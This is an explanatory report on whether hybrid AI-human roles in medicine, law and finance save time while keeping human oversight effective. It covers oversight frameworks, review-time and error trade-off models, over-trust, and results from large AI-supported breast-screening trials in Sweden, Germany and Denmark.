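# Whether hybrid AI-human roles raise productivity without weakening human oversight in regulated, high-stakes work

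## What is a hybrid AI-human role, and what counts as oversight?

A hybrid AI-human role is a job in which an AI system does part of the work and a person checks or completes that work, or makes the decision, and is responsible for the result. Such jobs exist in medicine, law, finance and public benefits administration, where a named professional or official usually remains responsible for the outcome whatever tools they use.

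A doctor who answers patients' messages may hold a hybrid AI-human role. Suppose a patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. A language model drafts a reply from her message and medical record, and the doctor reads the draft, edits it or leaves it unchanged, and sends it. The draft might say she can take ibuprofen even though her record lists a blood thinner that makes the combination dangerous. If the doctor catches the error, the patient is safe and the hospital has still saved some typing. Otherwise, the patient receives the wrong advice under the doctor's name.

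The arrangement can save time because the software takes over the typing or because the doctor stops reading closely. Either way, the measured result is fewer minutes per message. The question is whether such roles can save time while people still catch the AI's errors.

### Three arrangements

Hybrid roles differ in how much of the AI's output a person sees. In case-by-case review, a person checks every output before anyone uses it. The doctor's inbox works this way, and a court can handle unanswered debt claims the same way. When a debtor does not respond to a lawsuit, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, which is a ruling without a trial, and someone has to confirm that the papers support it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes the Default Assistant, a tool that helps a person judge each requirement in turn, including the debtor's address, the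 balance when the lender wrote off the debt, and the date of the last payment.

In triage, the AI sorts cases so that some get more human attention than others. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, uses the example of head CT scans. An AI tool marks suspect regions and gives each scan a probability of acute bleeding. If a hospital orders its reading queue by that probability, a radiologist sees likely bleeds sooner, but a bleed wrongly given a low probability waits longer.

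Under supervision by exception, the AI acts and a person steps in only on flagged or sampled cases. A bank might let its monitoring software clear most payments and have a compliance analyst investigate the ones it flags. The analyst will see a fraudulent payment that the software missed only if the bank also samples unflagged payments.

People may shift from one arrangement to another without anyone deciding to make the change. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked twelve people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science to oversee an AI system that graded student tests, and told them that examination rules required a human check. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many set out to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline cases or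 on the kinds of answer where they expected the AI to be weak, in effect doing their own triage. This finding is about how the work felt to them and doesn't show that selective checking caught more errors.

### Formal and effective oversight

Oversight is formal when a named person approves the AI's output, and effective when someone finds the errors and stops them. Formal oversight can easily exist without effective oversight. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader describes a credit officer who approves a loan after studying an AI risk score. The signature shows who was accountable but not who shaped the decision, since the system had already filtered the evidence and put one option first.

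Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. They judge its effectiveness by results, meaning whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Their framework distinguishes three levels of ambition:

- Handover: the person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence.
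- Error detection: the person recognises inadequate output and decides whether to override it.
- Synergy: the person corrects the bad outputs and leaves the good ones alone, to the point where the pair outperforms either one working separately.

Signing off AI-drafted text requires at least error detection, and the framework's five preconditions show how demanding that is for the doctor with the ibuprofen question. The right information has to be available, so the doctor needs the medication list as well as the draft. The doctor has to notice the relevant entry, which is harder if it is three screens away or the next patient is waiting. The doctor has to interpret it correctly, knowing that ibuprofen and blood thinners should not be taken together. The doctor must also be able to act, with the authority to reject the draft, the skill to write a better one, and the willingness to do it. Finally,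 the intervention has to be feasible at that moment, within the time and effort the working day allows. If any of these conditions fails, the draft can still be approved, but the approval loses most of its value. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor design can create an illusion of control, in which people carry the responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

An earlier paper, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024), looks more closely at the overseer. As Faas and colleagues summarise it, an overseer needs causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise a risk and deal with it), self-control (which an exhausted reviewer may lack) and fitting intentions (the motivation to do the job properly). Employers partly control this motivation. Productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs, which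 Gaube and colleagues list among the obstacles to oversight, undermine it.

These conditions come from argument and from older research on automation. Gaube and colleagues tried their framework as a documentation template in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, it showed that responsibility could blur between two designated overseers. The template can therefore help an organisation find gaps in a design, but the exercise does not show what share of errors reviewers would catch once those gaps were closed.

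*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measures whether people catch an AI's errors, though in programming rather than regulated work. It separates perceived oversight (how carefully people believe they checked), behavioural oversight (what they visibly did, such as running tests or rereading the requirements) and effective oversight (whether they resolved the defect). In the experiment, 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a seeded error, which is an error researchers plant to test whether reviewers find it. The code still passed the automatic checks supplied, but the instructions had warned that those checks covered only basic functionality.

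Participants fixed 28 of 71 such errors. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were a little more informative, averaging 4.14 for the errors they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

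The participants were mostly intermediate programmers in a laboratory, where mistakes could not harm a patient or client, so their success rate is weak evidence of how doctors or loan officers would perform. The finding on confidence is more worrying for regulated work, because a sign-off, much like the confidence rating, records the reviewer's belief that the work is right.

### Four outcomes of a review

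An AI output can be right or wrong, and the reviewer can accept it or change it.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | Correct acceptance | Incorrect override: the change introduces an error |
| **AI wrong** | Escaped error | Correct override, if the change repairs the error |

An override is a reviewer's decision to reject or change the AI's output, and it can be right or wrong. An escaped error is one that remains when the reviewer hands over the work or the decision takes effect. The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer finds and corrects; in the programming experiment it was 39%. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, lowers the catch rate. A reviewer who distrusts all of the AI's output makes good work worse by overriding it.

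A hypothetical example shows why both kinds of mistake matter. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 replies to patients, and 50 contain an error. The reviewer corrects 20 of these, a catch rate of 40%, and misses 30. The reviewer also introduces errors into 10 correct drafts. Patients then receive 40 wrong replies, compared with 50 without review, so errors fall by only 20%. A manager who counted overrides could not tell this reviewer from one who corrected 30 errors and introduced none, because both made 30 overrides.

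Errors also differ in how visible they are to the reviewer. An error of commission is something false or harmful in the output, such as the advice to take ibuprofen. An error of omission is a failure to include something needed, as when the reply about back pain doesn't say that numbness in the legs calls for urgent care. Nothing on the page signals an omission, so to catch it the reviewer has to know already what belongs there or go back to the source.

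A catch rate also depends on what counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026) is a census of errors in notes from three AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from consultations. Twelve search passes over each note found 13,678 candidate errors in total. A panel of two AI models then reviewed the candidates that passed a filter for importance, with instructions to refute each one if doing so was at all defensible. Almost all of this review's effect on the final count came from the standard in the instructions, and very little came from the make-up of the panel. Two hospitals that report different catch rates may therefore differ mainly in how they count errors.

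### Why speed and checking compete

Review is part of the work, so an employer who measures cases per hour will record a productivity gain whenever reviewers check less, whether or not they miss more errors.

Case-by-case review also limits the productivity gain. If a person needs H minutes to do a task unaided and R minutes to review an AI's version, the speed-up cannot exceed H/R, even if the AI delivers its draft instantly. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies this to GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, and finds that review time alone caps the speed-up from GPT-5 at 3.6 times, because review takes about 28% as long as doing the task. Better drafts raise that cap only if they also take less time to review. Reviewing fewer outputs also gets past the cap, which is the productivity case for triage and supervision by exception.

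In the programming experiment, participants took an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference is time spent fixing the error. Still, if productivity were measured by time alone, participants would look more productive when they missed the error.

This conflict can be avoided. In the default-judgment study, people who used the Default Assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than people without it. They also reviewed requirements 24% to 34% faster, depending on the requirement, although the time difference was not statistically significant for two of them. The tool supplied citations, which probably saved people more time finding evidence than judging it. These figures measure the person and the tool together, so they don't show how many of the tool's errors people caught.

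### The ironies of automation

This difficulty predates language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) observed that a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable, and automates as much as possible, still leaves the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are mostly monitoring and taking over when something goes wrong. Both depend on skills that fade with disuse, and takeovers tend to come when the process is behaving unusually and the operator needs more skill than average. Automating the easy parts of the job can therefore make the hard parts harder. Monitoring is also hard to sustain, because even a motivated person can pay effective attention for only about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, Bainbridge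 noted, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge argued that if a computer is installed because human judgment is not good enough, it is unclear on what basis a human should decide that the computer is wrong. She concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Part of her argument rests on speed, because no operator can check a fast control system in real time. That part applies less to a doctor reviewing a draft reply, who can stop and think. But the doctor must still decide whose judgment to accept, and may still lose skills that go unused.

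### How common these roles are

Surveys of workers in general suggest that this kind of shared work is widespread, though they measure it loosely. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a probability survey of 1,106 employed US adults, found that the share using AI for a given task ranged from 25% of those who maintain records to 57% of those who design software. The AI usually did only part of the task. In those cases, 37% of tasks took less time than before, compared with 53% when the AI did most or all of the work. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer.

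Workers used 66% of the outputs unchanged or with minor edits and largely redid 5%. The survey did not measure errors, so light editing could mean good drafts or poor checking. Epoch AI cautions that editing is not a direct measure of quality.

Other surveys ask about managing AI, which includes more than checking it. BCG (2026), a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI, surveyed 11,749 workers. Of these, 47% said they spend more time managing and directing AI than doing the work itself, and 41% reported a heavier cognitive load. The 47% figure is based on workers' own estimates of their time.

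A late-2026 JobAssist survey of close to 5,000 workers comes closest to measuring whether employers recognise the work. The figures here are second-hand, from *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), which takes them from the trade publication HR Dive. Among people who use several AI systems, 59% said that delegating to those systems and managing them had become a meaningful part of their job, but only 24% said it appeared in their job description or performance goals. If checking is equally absent from job descriptions, many hybrid roles do not meet Gaube and colleagues' definition of deliberate oversight, which requires an employer to assign the task to particular people and train them for it. HR Dive also reports that 25% of workers whose employers expect them to use AI have received no training, and that a third of workers say learning, using and checking AI takes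 as long as their old way of working.

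## How can time saved be weighed against errors let through?

A survey such as Epoch AI's can show that people spend less time on a task, but anyone deciding about a hybrid role also has to consider errors. Lijo proposes measuring both, and uses them to calculate how serious an error must be to cancel out the time saved.

Both measurements compare assisted work (A) with unaided work (B). Time saved is the share of the unaided time that assisted workers do not spend:

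τ = 1 − E[T_A] / E[T_B]

Here T is a worker's time from receiving the task to handing over the result, including prompting, waiting, checking and repairs, and E means the average. Excess escaped errors are the difference between two probabilities:

δ = Pr(D_A) − Pr(D_B)

Pr(D) is the chance that finished work still contains an error that an independent auditor would find. The auditor examines both kinds of work without knowing which is which. A negative δ means the assisted work contains fewer errors.

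τ compares average times, so it gives the share of total hours saved. Other ways of averaging can give a different answer. Lijo reanalysed a trial by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, in which 16 software developers completed 246 tasks with or without AI. AI made the developers 19% slower when measured by typical tasks and 24% slower when measured by total hours.

Some results need no weighing. If AI makes the work faster and no less accurate, the employer gains on both counts, and if it makes the work slower and no more accurate, the employer loses. In the remaining cases someone has to put a price on an error. Suppose each escaped error costs c minutes to deal with later. Per task, the AI saves τ·E[T_B] minutes now and adds δ·c minutes later, so the net saving is τ·E[T_B] − δ·c. Setting this to zero gives the break-even cost of an error:

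λ* = τ·E[T_B] / δ

An AI that saves time but adds errors is worth using only if an error costs less than λ*, while one that slows people down but removes errors is worth using only if an error costs more than λ*.

The result depends on how many errors the audit catches. If auditors miss half the errors in both kinds of work, the measured δ is half its true value and the calculated λ* is twice its true value. A lax audit therefore makes a fast, error-prone arrangement look better than it is.

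### A worked example

In an invented example, an unaided worker takes 30 minutes per case, and 4% of finished cases contain an error. An AI produces drafts that are wrong in 10% of cases. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes checking and correcting each draft catches 80% of the errors, so 2% of cases go out wrong. A reviewer who spends 6 minutes catches 40%, so 6% go out wrong.

The table adds the minutes spent on a case to the average later cost of its errors.

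| Way of working | Minutes per case | Escaped errors | Total if an error costs 100 minutes | Total if it costs 600 | Total if it costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 30 | 4% | 34 | 54 | 110 |
| AI draft, 15-minute review | 15 | 2% | 17 | 27 | 55 |
| AI draft, 6-minute review | 6 | 6% | 12 | 42 | 126 |

The 15-minute review is better than unaided work however heavily errors are weighted, because it is faster and lets through fewer errors. The 6-minute review saves 24 minutes per case compared with unaided work but lets through two more errors per hundred cases, so it breaks even at 24 / 0.02 = 1,200 minutes per error. Compared with the 15-minute review, it saves only 9 minutes per case and lets through four more errors per hundred cases, so it breaks even at 9 / 0.04 = 225 minutes per error.

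The choice of comparison can therefore change the decision. If an error takes ten hours to fix, a manager who compares the 6-minute review only with unaided work will find a net saving of 12 minutes per case and approve it, although the 15-minute review would have saved 27. Whenever an error takes between 225 and 1,200 minutes to fix, the 6-minute review saves time over unaided work but less than the 15-minute review would. An employer deciding how long reviewers should spend on each case needs to compare review times with each other as well as with unaided work.

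Few published studies report the figures this calculation needs, but Lijo found them in an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. They gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% were right. The AI saved 11.5 minutes per task and added 24.5 wrong answers per hundred, so λ* is about 47 minutes. The time saved was worthwhile only if someone could find and undo a wrong answer in less than 47 minutes, which is not much longer than the whole task took without AI.

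### How much time is there to save?

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, shows how much review time limits GPT-5's speed-up. On 220 of these tasks, experts reported taking an average of 404 minutes to do the work themselves. GPT-5 produced a version in about 4.5 minutes, and reviewing a model's version took 109 minutes. GPT-5 is therefore about 90 times faster than the experts if nobody reads the result (404 / 4.5), but at most 3.6 times faster once review is included (404 / (4.5 + 109)).

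Reaching that figure would require every draft to be usable as it stood. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated what happens when an expert asks for one draft, reviews it, and does the whole task from scratch if the draft is not good enough. They counted a draft as good enough when graders preferred it to a human expert's version, which happened 39% of the time for GPT-5. The average time is then

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

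and the speed-up is only 1.12 times. Asking for new drafts until one is good enough raises it to 1.39 times. With GPT-4o, whose drafts won 12.5% of comparisons, the one-draft method would make the expert slower than working alone, because the failed reviews take more time than the good drafts save.

Lijo treats the full redo as the worst case, since many flawed drafts need only a small repair, and puts the true speed-up between 1.12 and 3.6 times. Drafts have also improved a great deal. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT‑5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons, although counting ties makes that measure more generous than the 39% for GPT-5. If experts accepted every win or tie, and the other times stayed the same, the one-draft method would be about 2.3 times as fast as unaided work, well below the cap.

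The 109 minutes is a stand-in for the time a professional review would take. It is how long graders took when they first judged a task, and a grader ranking anonymous documents has less at stake than a professional signing one.

Recorded working times suggest a smaller gain than the cap allows. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) used records of experts completing the same 220 tasks with and without Claude models. Including time for prompting, waiting, review and correction, the experts using AI spent about 23% less time on average, a speed-up of roughly 1.3 times. Different people worked with and without AI, so differences between them may explain some of the gap.

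These studies provide much less evidence about errors that get past review. Patwardhan and colleagues do their calculation as if the review caught every bad draft. They acknowledge that it leaves out the consequences of catastrophic mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of the GPT-5 drafts that had lost to human work as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses. Zeinali and colleagues found that an AI system working alone matched the AI-assisted experts' work about half as often as it matched the unaided experts' work. This suggests that assistance did not lower quality, but another AI model judged the work by comparing pairs of documents, and nobody counted the remaining errors.

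### How long should a reviewer check?

Since review takes so much of the remaining time, an employer will want to know how much of it is worthwhile. Lijo's model of checking borrows from wartime research on searching for ships and submarines. Suppose a draft contains one error and the reviewer has no idea where it is. The time needed to find it varies, with an average of κ (kappa) minutes. The chance of finding it within V minutes is then

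s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

If κ is 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15, finding fewer in each additional minute.

Now suppose a share q of drafts contain an error, that repairing an error found in review takes R minutes, and that one that escapes costs c minutes later. After V minutes of checking, the chance that an undiscovered error remains is q·e^(−V/κ). One more minute of checking finds such an error with a probability of about 1/κ and saves c − R minutes when it does. That minute is therefore worth spending only while

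q·e^(−V/κ) × (c − R) / κ > 1

Before any checking has taken place, the exponential term equals 1. The error rate below which checking does not pay is therefore

q† = κ / (c − R)

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped error loses 600, which makes q† about 0.85%. If the AI's error rate, q, is below q†, checking its work takes more time than it saves on average. If q is higher, the reviewer should keep checking until the chance of a remaining error falls to 0.85%, which takes κ·ln(q/q†) minutes.

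The error rate at this stopping point does not depend on how good the AI is. When 10% of drafts are wrong, the best checking time is 12.3 minutes, and 0.85% of cases go out with an error. If a better model lowers the share of wrong drafts to 1%, the best checking time falls to 0.8 minutes, which saves the employer 11.5 minutes per case, but 0.85% of cases still go out with an error. The finished work becomes more accurate only when the AI's error rate falls below 0.85%, and by then the reviewer has stopped checking.

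The catch rate also falls, from 92% to 15%, even though the reviewer is behaving sensibly in both cases. A low catch rate therefore does not prove careless review unless one also knows how often the AI errs and how serious its errors are.

Making errors easier to find leaves fewer of them in the finished work. If citations beside each claim cut κ from 5 minutes to 2.5, q† and the share of errors that a sensible reviewer lets through both fall by half. The Default Assistant, which supplied citations to people reviewing debt claims, is a tool of this kind.

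### Why over-trust looks efficient

Over-trust means believing that the AI errs less often than it does. Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong and the reviewer believes the figure is 1%. The reviewer checks for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3 and spends less time on repairs because they find fewer errors. In total, measured time falls by about 12.3 minutes per case.

Meanwhile, the share of cases that go out wrong rises tenfold, from 0.85% to 8.5%. At 600 minutes per error, the extra errors cost 45.8 minutes per case. Subtracting the time saved leaves a loss of 33.5 minutes. In general, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m loses

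κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

minutes per case, provided the AI errs often enough that the reviewer still does some checking. The loss is lopsided. A reviewer who thinks the AI errs ten times more often than it does loses only 7 minutes, all of it in unnecessary checking.

Lijo tested the effects of over-trust on AI reviewers, not people. The reviewer, a Claude model, received briefs containing nine figures from company accounts, some with a planted error. It could look up each figure in the original filing. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 600. In one part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs contained an error. When told the true rate, the reviewer let no errors through. When told that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. It saved 21 minutes of checking per brief, but the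 escaped errors added 135 minutes per brief later.

The same reviewer also differed from the model in that it almost always looked up every figure or none, whereas the model predicts that lookups increase gradually with the stated error rate. The reviewer's instructions gave it the costs and the error rate, so it only had to do the arithmetic. Tired doctors with full inboxes work under different conditions, so experiments on over-trust in people are a better guide to how they behave.

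### When the assumptions fail

The model assumes that each draft contains at most one error. A long clinical note can contain several, and a reviewer who stops after finding one will miss the rest. Even for a reviewer who keeps going, catching every error is harder than catching one. If each error takes 5 minutes to find on average, and finding one does not help with the others, then 12.3 minutes of checking gives a 92% chance of catching a single error but only a 77% chance of catching all three errors in a note that has three. The model also assumes that every repair works and that reviewers never change something correct. In practice, reviewers sometimes introduce errors, and an audit of finished work will include these in δ.

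Lijo shows that an over-trusting reviewer is never slower and never lets through fewer errors, whatever the shape of the detection curve. The finding that a better AI leaves the escaped-error rate unchanged depends more on the assumptions. It holds only approximately if the reviewer stops at the first error, and with other detection curves the rate changes as the AI improves.

A reviewer also needs to know the AI's error rate, which a hospital has to estimate by auditing drafts on its own cases. When errors are rare, this takes hundreds of drafts. Even a correct average can mislead. Suppose half of the drafts are routine, with a 1% error rate, and half are difficult, with a 19% rate. A reviewer who knows only the 10% average will spend 12.3 minutes on every draft, when the routine ones warrant less than a minute and the difficult ones about 15. Triage can improve on this if the AI can identify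 the difficult cases.

The assumption most likely to fail in ordinary employment is that the reviewer bears the loss from errors. Suppose an escaped error wastes 600 minutes in total, but only 60 of them are the reviewer's. For the reviewer, q† is now 5 / (60 − 10), or 10%. If the AI errs in 10% of drafts, even a reviewer who knows that rate exactly has nothing to gain from checking, and every error goes through.

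*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this difference in interests. A worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result, while the employer sees only the outcome. In the paper's standard example, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks alone and the AI at 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, and the employer gives the worker's effort 30% of its full weight. If a task takes 3 units of effort, a worker who hands it over unchecked loses 1.4 units of expected success but saves the 3 units of effort, for a net gain of 1.6. The employer loses 2.6 units of expected success and gains 0.9 from the saved effort, for a net loss of 1.7.

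A more capable AI can make this worse. If the AI in the example succeeded only 40% of the time, the same worker would do the task unaided and succeed 75% of the time. If the AI improves to 65%, a worker who is poor at checking hands the task over, and the success rate drops from 75% to 65%. Workers who are good at checking can gain from the same improvement. Overestimating the AI increases the loss, because more workers then delegate tasks they would have done better themselves.

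Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. With AI, the clinician's average time per case fell from 172.5 to 116.8 seconds, and the share of cases that fully matched expert labels fell from 44.7% to 39.5%. On those figures, λ* would be about 18 minutes per error. But the drop in accuracy amounts to two cases, and they present the exercise as a demonstration of method, so it isn't evidence about clinicians in general.

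### Harms that minutes may not pay for

All these calculations subtract the harm errors cause from the time saved, but in regulated work one party usually saves the time and another suffers the harm. If a doctor approves a draft telling a patient on blood thinners to take ibuprofen, the hospital may face a complaint and a few hours of paperwork, while the patient may have a serious bleed. A hospital that counts only its own time will set c too low and choose too short a review.

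Including the patient's harm means deciding how many minutes of a doctor's time a bleed is worth. Health economists make similar judgments when deciding how much a health service should pay for a given improvement in health, and Lijo notes that λ* has the same form as their measure of cost-effectiveness. There is a good argument for making this judgment openly, since unaided doctors also make mistakes, the time saved may go to other patients, and any limit on review time implicitly puts a value on the errors that remain. The stronger objection is about who decides that value, because the hospital keeps the saved time and the patient, who bears the risk, has usually not been asked.

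Averaging the harm per error also hides rare disasters. The 6-minute review breaks even with unaided work when the average error is counted as 1,200 minutes of lost time. If 99 errors in 100 are counted as 100 minutes each and the last as 100,000, the average is about 1,100 minutes and the review is slightly better than unaided work. If two errors in 100 are that serious, the average is about 2,100 minutes and the review is worse. Few employers could measure the frequency of such errors precisely enough to tell these situations apart.

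Legal duties are even harder to include in the calculation. A lawyer who files an invented citation has misled the court, however many hours the software saved on other cases. An agency that owes each benefits claimant a proper decision cannot justify wrongly refusing a claim by showing that it cut waiting times.

Where such duties apply, an employer can first set a limit on the errors let through, then look for the fastest arrangement that meets it. In the worked example, a rule that the error rate with AI must not exceed the unaided 4% excludes the 6-minute review, whatever an error costs. The 15-minute review meets the limit and still halves the time.

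## What did the large breast-screening studies find?

A Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women tested whether radiologists could do far fewer readings without the rate of cancers found after a clear scan rising by more than the protocol allowed.

Breast screening programmes X-ray the breasts of women who have no symptoms. In most European programmes, two radiologists independently read each mammogram, a practice called double reading. If either suspects cancer, radiologists discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Double reading finds more cancers than single reading but takes about twice the work, and nearly all of the readings find no cancer. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) report in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* that Norway's programme recalled 3.2% of women in 2024 and found cancer in 0.63%. Double reading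 also misses many cancers. Germany's programme detected about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

An AI system can triage scans by ranking how suspicious they look, so that one radiologist instead of two reads the likely normal ones. A person still reads every scan. The risk is greater when the AI ranks a cancer low, because only one radiologist can then catch it, and that radiologist may know the scan was ranked low.

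### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned women to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, a program called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. Scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and scans scoring 10 went to two, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Because MASAI tested fewer readings and AI help with each reading together, its results do not show the effect of either one alone.

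*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes three analyses that the researchers published. The first was a safety check on 80,033 women. Screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The second covered the whole trial, in which screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). Radiologists did 44% fewer screen readings in the AI group.

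A higher detection rate doesn't prove that the arrangement is safe. The AI's marks might help radiologists find many small tumours while removing the second reader lets some dangerous ones through. The detection rate would still rise, and nobody would know about the missed cancers at the time of the scan.

Many of those cancers are found later as interval cancers. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled scan. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues examine these cancers in the third analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that interval cancers are typically more aggressive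 and that their frequency is a central measure of how well screening works.

Interval cancers are a strong test of a hybrid role because they include both cancers that the AI ranked low and the single reader then missed, and cancers that the AI marked but the radiologists dismissed. The count is an imperfect measure of missed cancers, since some interval cancers started growing after the scan and some slow-growing cancers that readers missed won't be found until the next screening. But random assignment should give both groups similar numbers of new cancers, so a large difference in interval cancers would suggest that one arrangement missed more than the other.

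MASAI recorded 82 interval cancers with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 without (1.76 per 1,000). The rate ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The protocol allowed the rate to be up to 20% higher with AI, and the interval's upper limit was just below that margin, so screening with AI met the trial's standard for non-inferiority. The result doesn't show that AI lowered the rate, because the interval includes everything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count but claims more than the statistics support.

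The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. The AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers, and the comparison group had 89. For the more aggressive subtypes, the counts were 43 and 59. Gommers and colleagues present these figures only as description.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.031). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports groups of 53,043 and 52,872 women, so screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. The AI group therefore had nearly 80 more cancers found by screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the groups were otherwise alike, most of the extra cancers would have stayed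 undetected until the next screening without AI, or never caused trouble. Sensitivity counts all of them as successes, so the interval cancers are better evidence of what AI-supported screening misses.

### Germany's tag and safety net

Germany's PRAIM study is larger but not randomised. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites, where 119 radiologists could use an AI system from the company Vara. At least one author is affiliated with Vara. Two radiologists still read every scan, so the study tested AI as an aid and did not reduce the number of readings.

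The system tagged 59% of scans in the AI group as "normal" because it rated them highly unsuspicious. It also had a safety net for the 1.5% it rated highly suspicious. The radiologist first read such a scan without help. If the radiologist judged it clear, an alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the suggestion. Eisemann and colleagues expected this to limit automation bias because the alert came only after the radiologist had reached a verdict.

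Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them. They estimate that screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

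These estimates depend heavily on a statistical adjustment. Radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read the scans tagged normal and then returned to their old software for the rest, partly because the new viewer at first lacked a zoom function they wanted for difficult cases. As a result, the comparison group had a disproportionate number of suspicious scans. Without the adjustment, the gap in detection rates was much smaller, at 6.4 versus 6.0 per 1,000.

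Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group, judging by the AI's tag and the pair of radiologists involved. As a check, they ran the same analysis on a placebo intervention and found almost no effect, as expected. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) remain unconvinced in their meta-analysis of 26 studies, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, because radiologists who opt for AI may differ from those who don't. Adjusting for reader pairs answers part of that objection, but it can't correct for unrecorded reasons for choosing a viewer. PRAIM's 2025 results also leave out interval cancers, so they don't show which cancers the radiologists missed.

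### Denmark before and after

The Capital Region of Denmark began using the AI system Transpara for all its breast screening in November 2021. In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared 60,751 women screened in roughly the year before with 58,246 screened in the year after. After the change, one senior radiologist read each scan the AI gave a low score, and two radiologists read the others with the AI's help. A radiologist always made the final decision, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital*.

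Radiologists did 33.5% fewer readings. Detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, and false positives (women recalled who turned out not to have cancer) fell from 23.9 to 16.3 per 1,000.

The typical gap since a woman's previous screening also grew between the two years, from 845 to 993 days, which gave tumours five more months to grow large enough to see. Ilse Vejborg, who runs the programme, addressed this by comparing women with similar gaps. In *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Vejborg, 2026), detection was higher with AI in all three groups, but the difference was statistically significant only in the middle one, where detection rose from 6.4 to 9.6 per 1,000.

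The drop in recalls may reflect an unusually high rate in the year before AI was introduced. The programme recalled 3.09% of women that year and 2.46% afterwards, but Vejborg gives a rate of 2.5% for the previous screening round.

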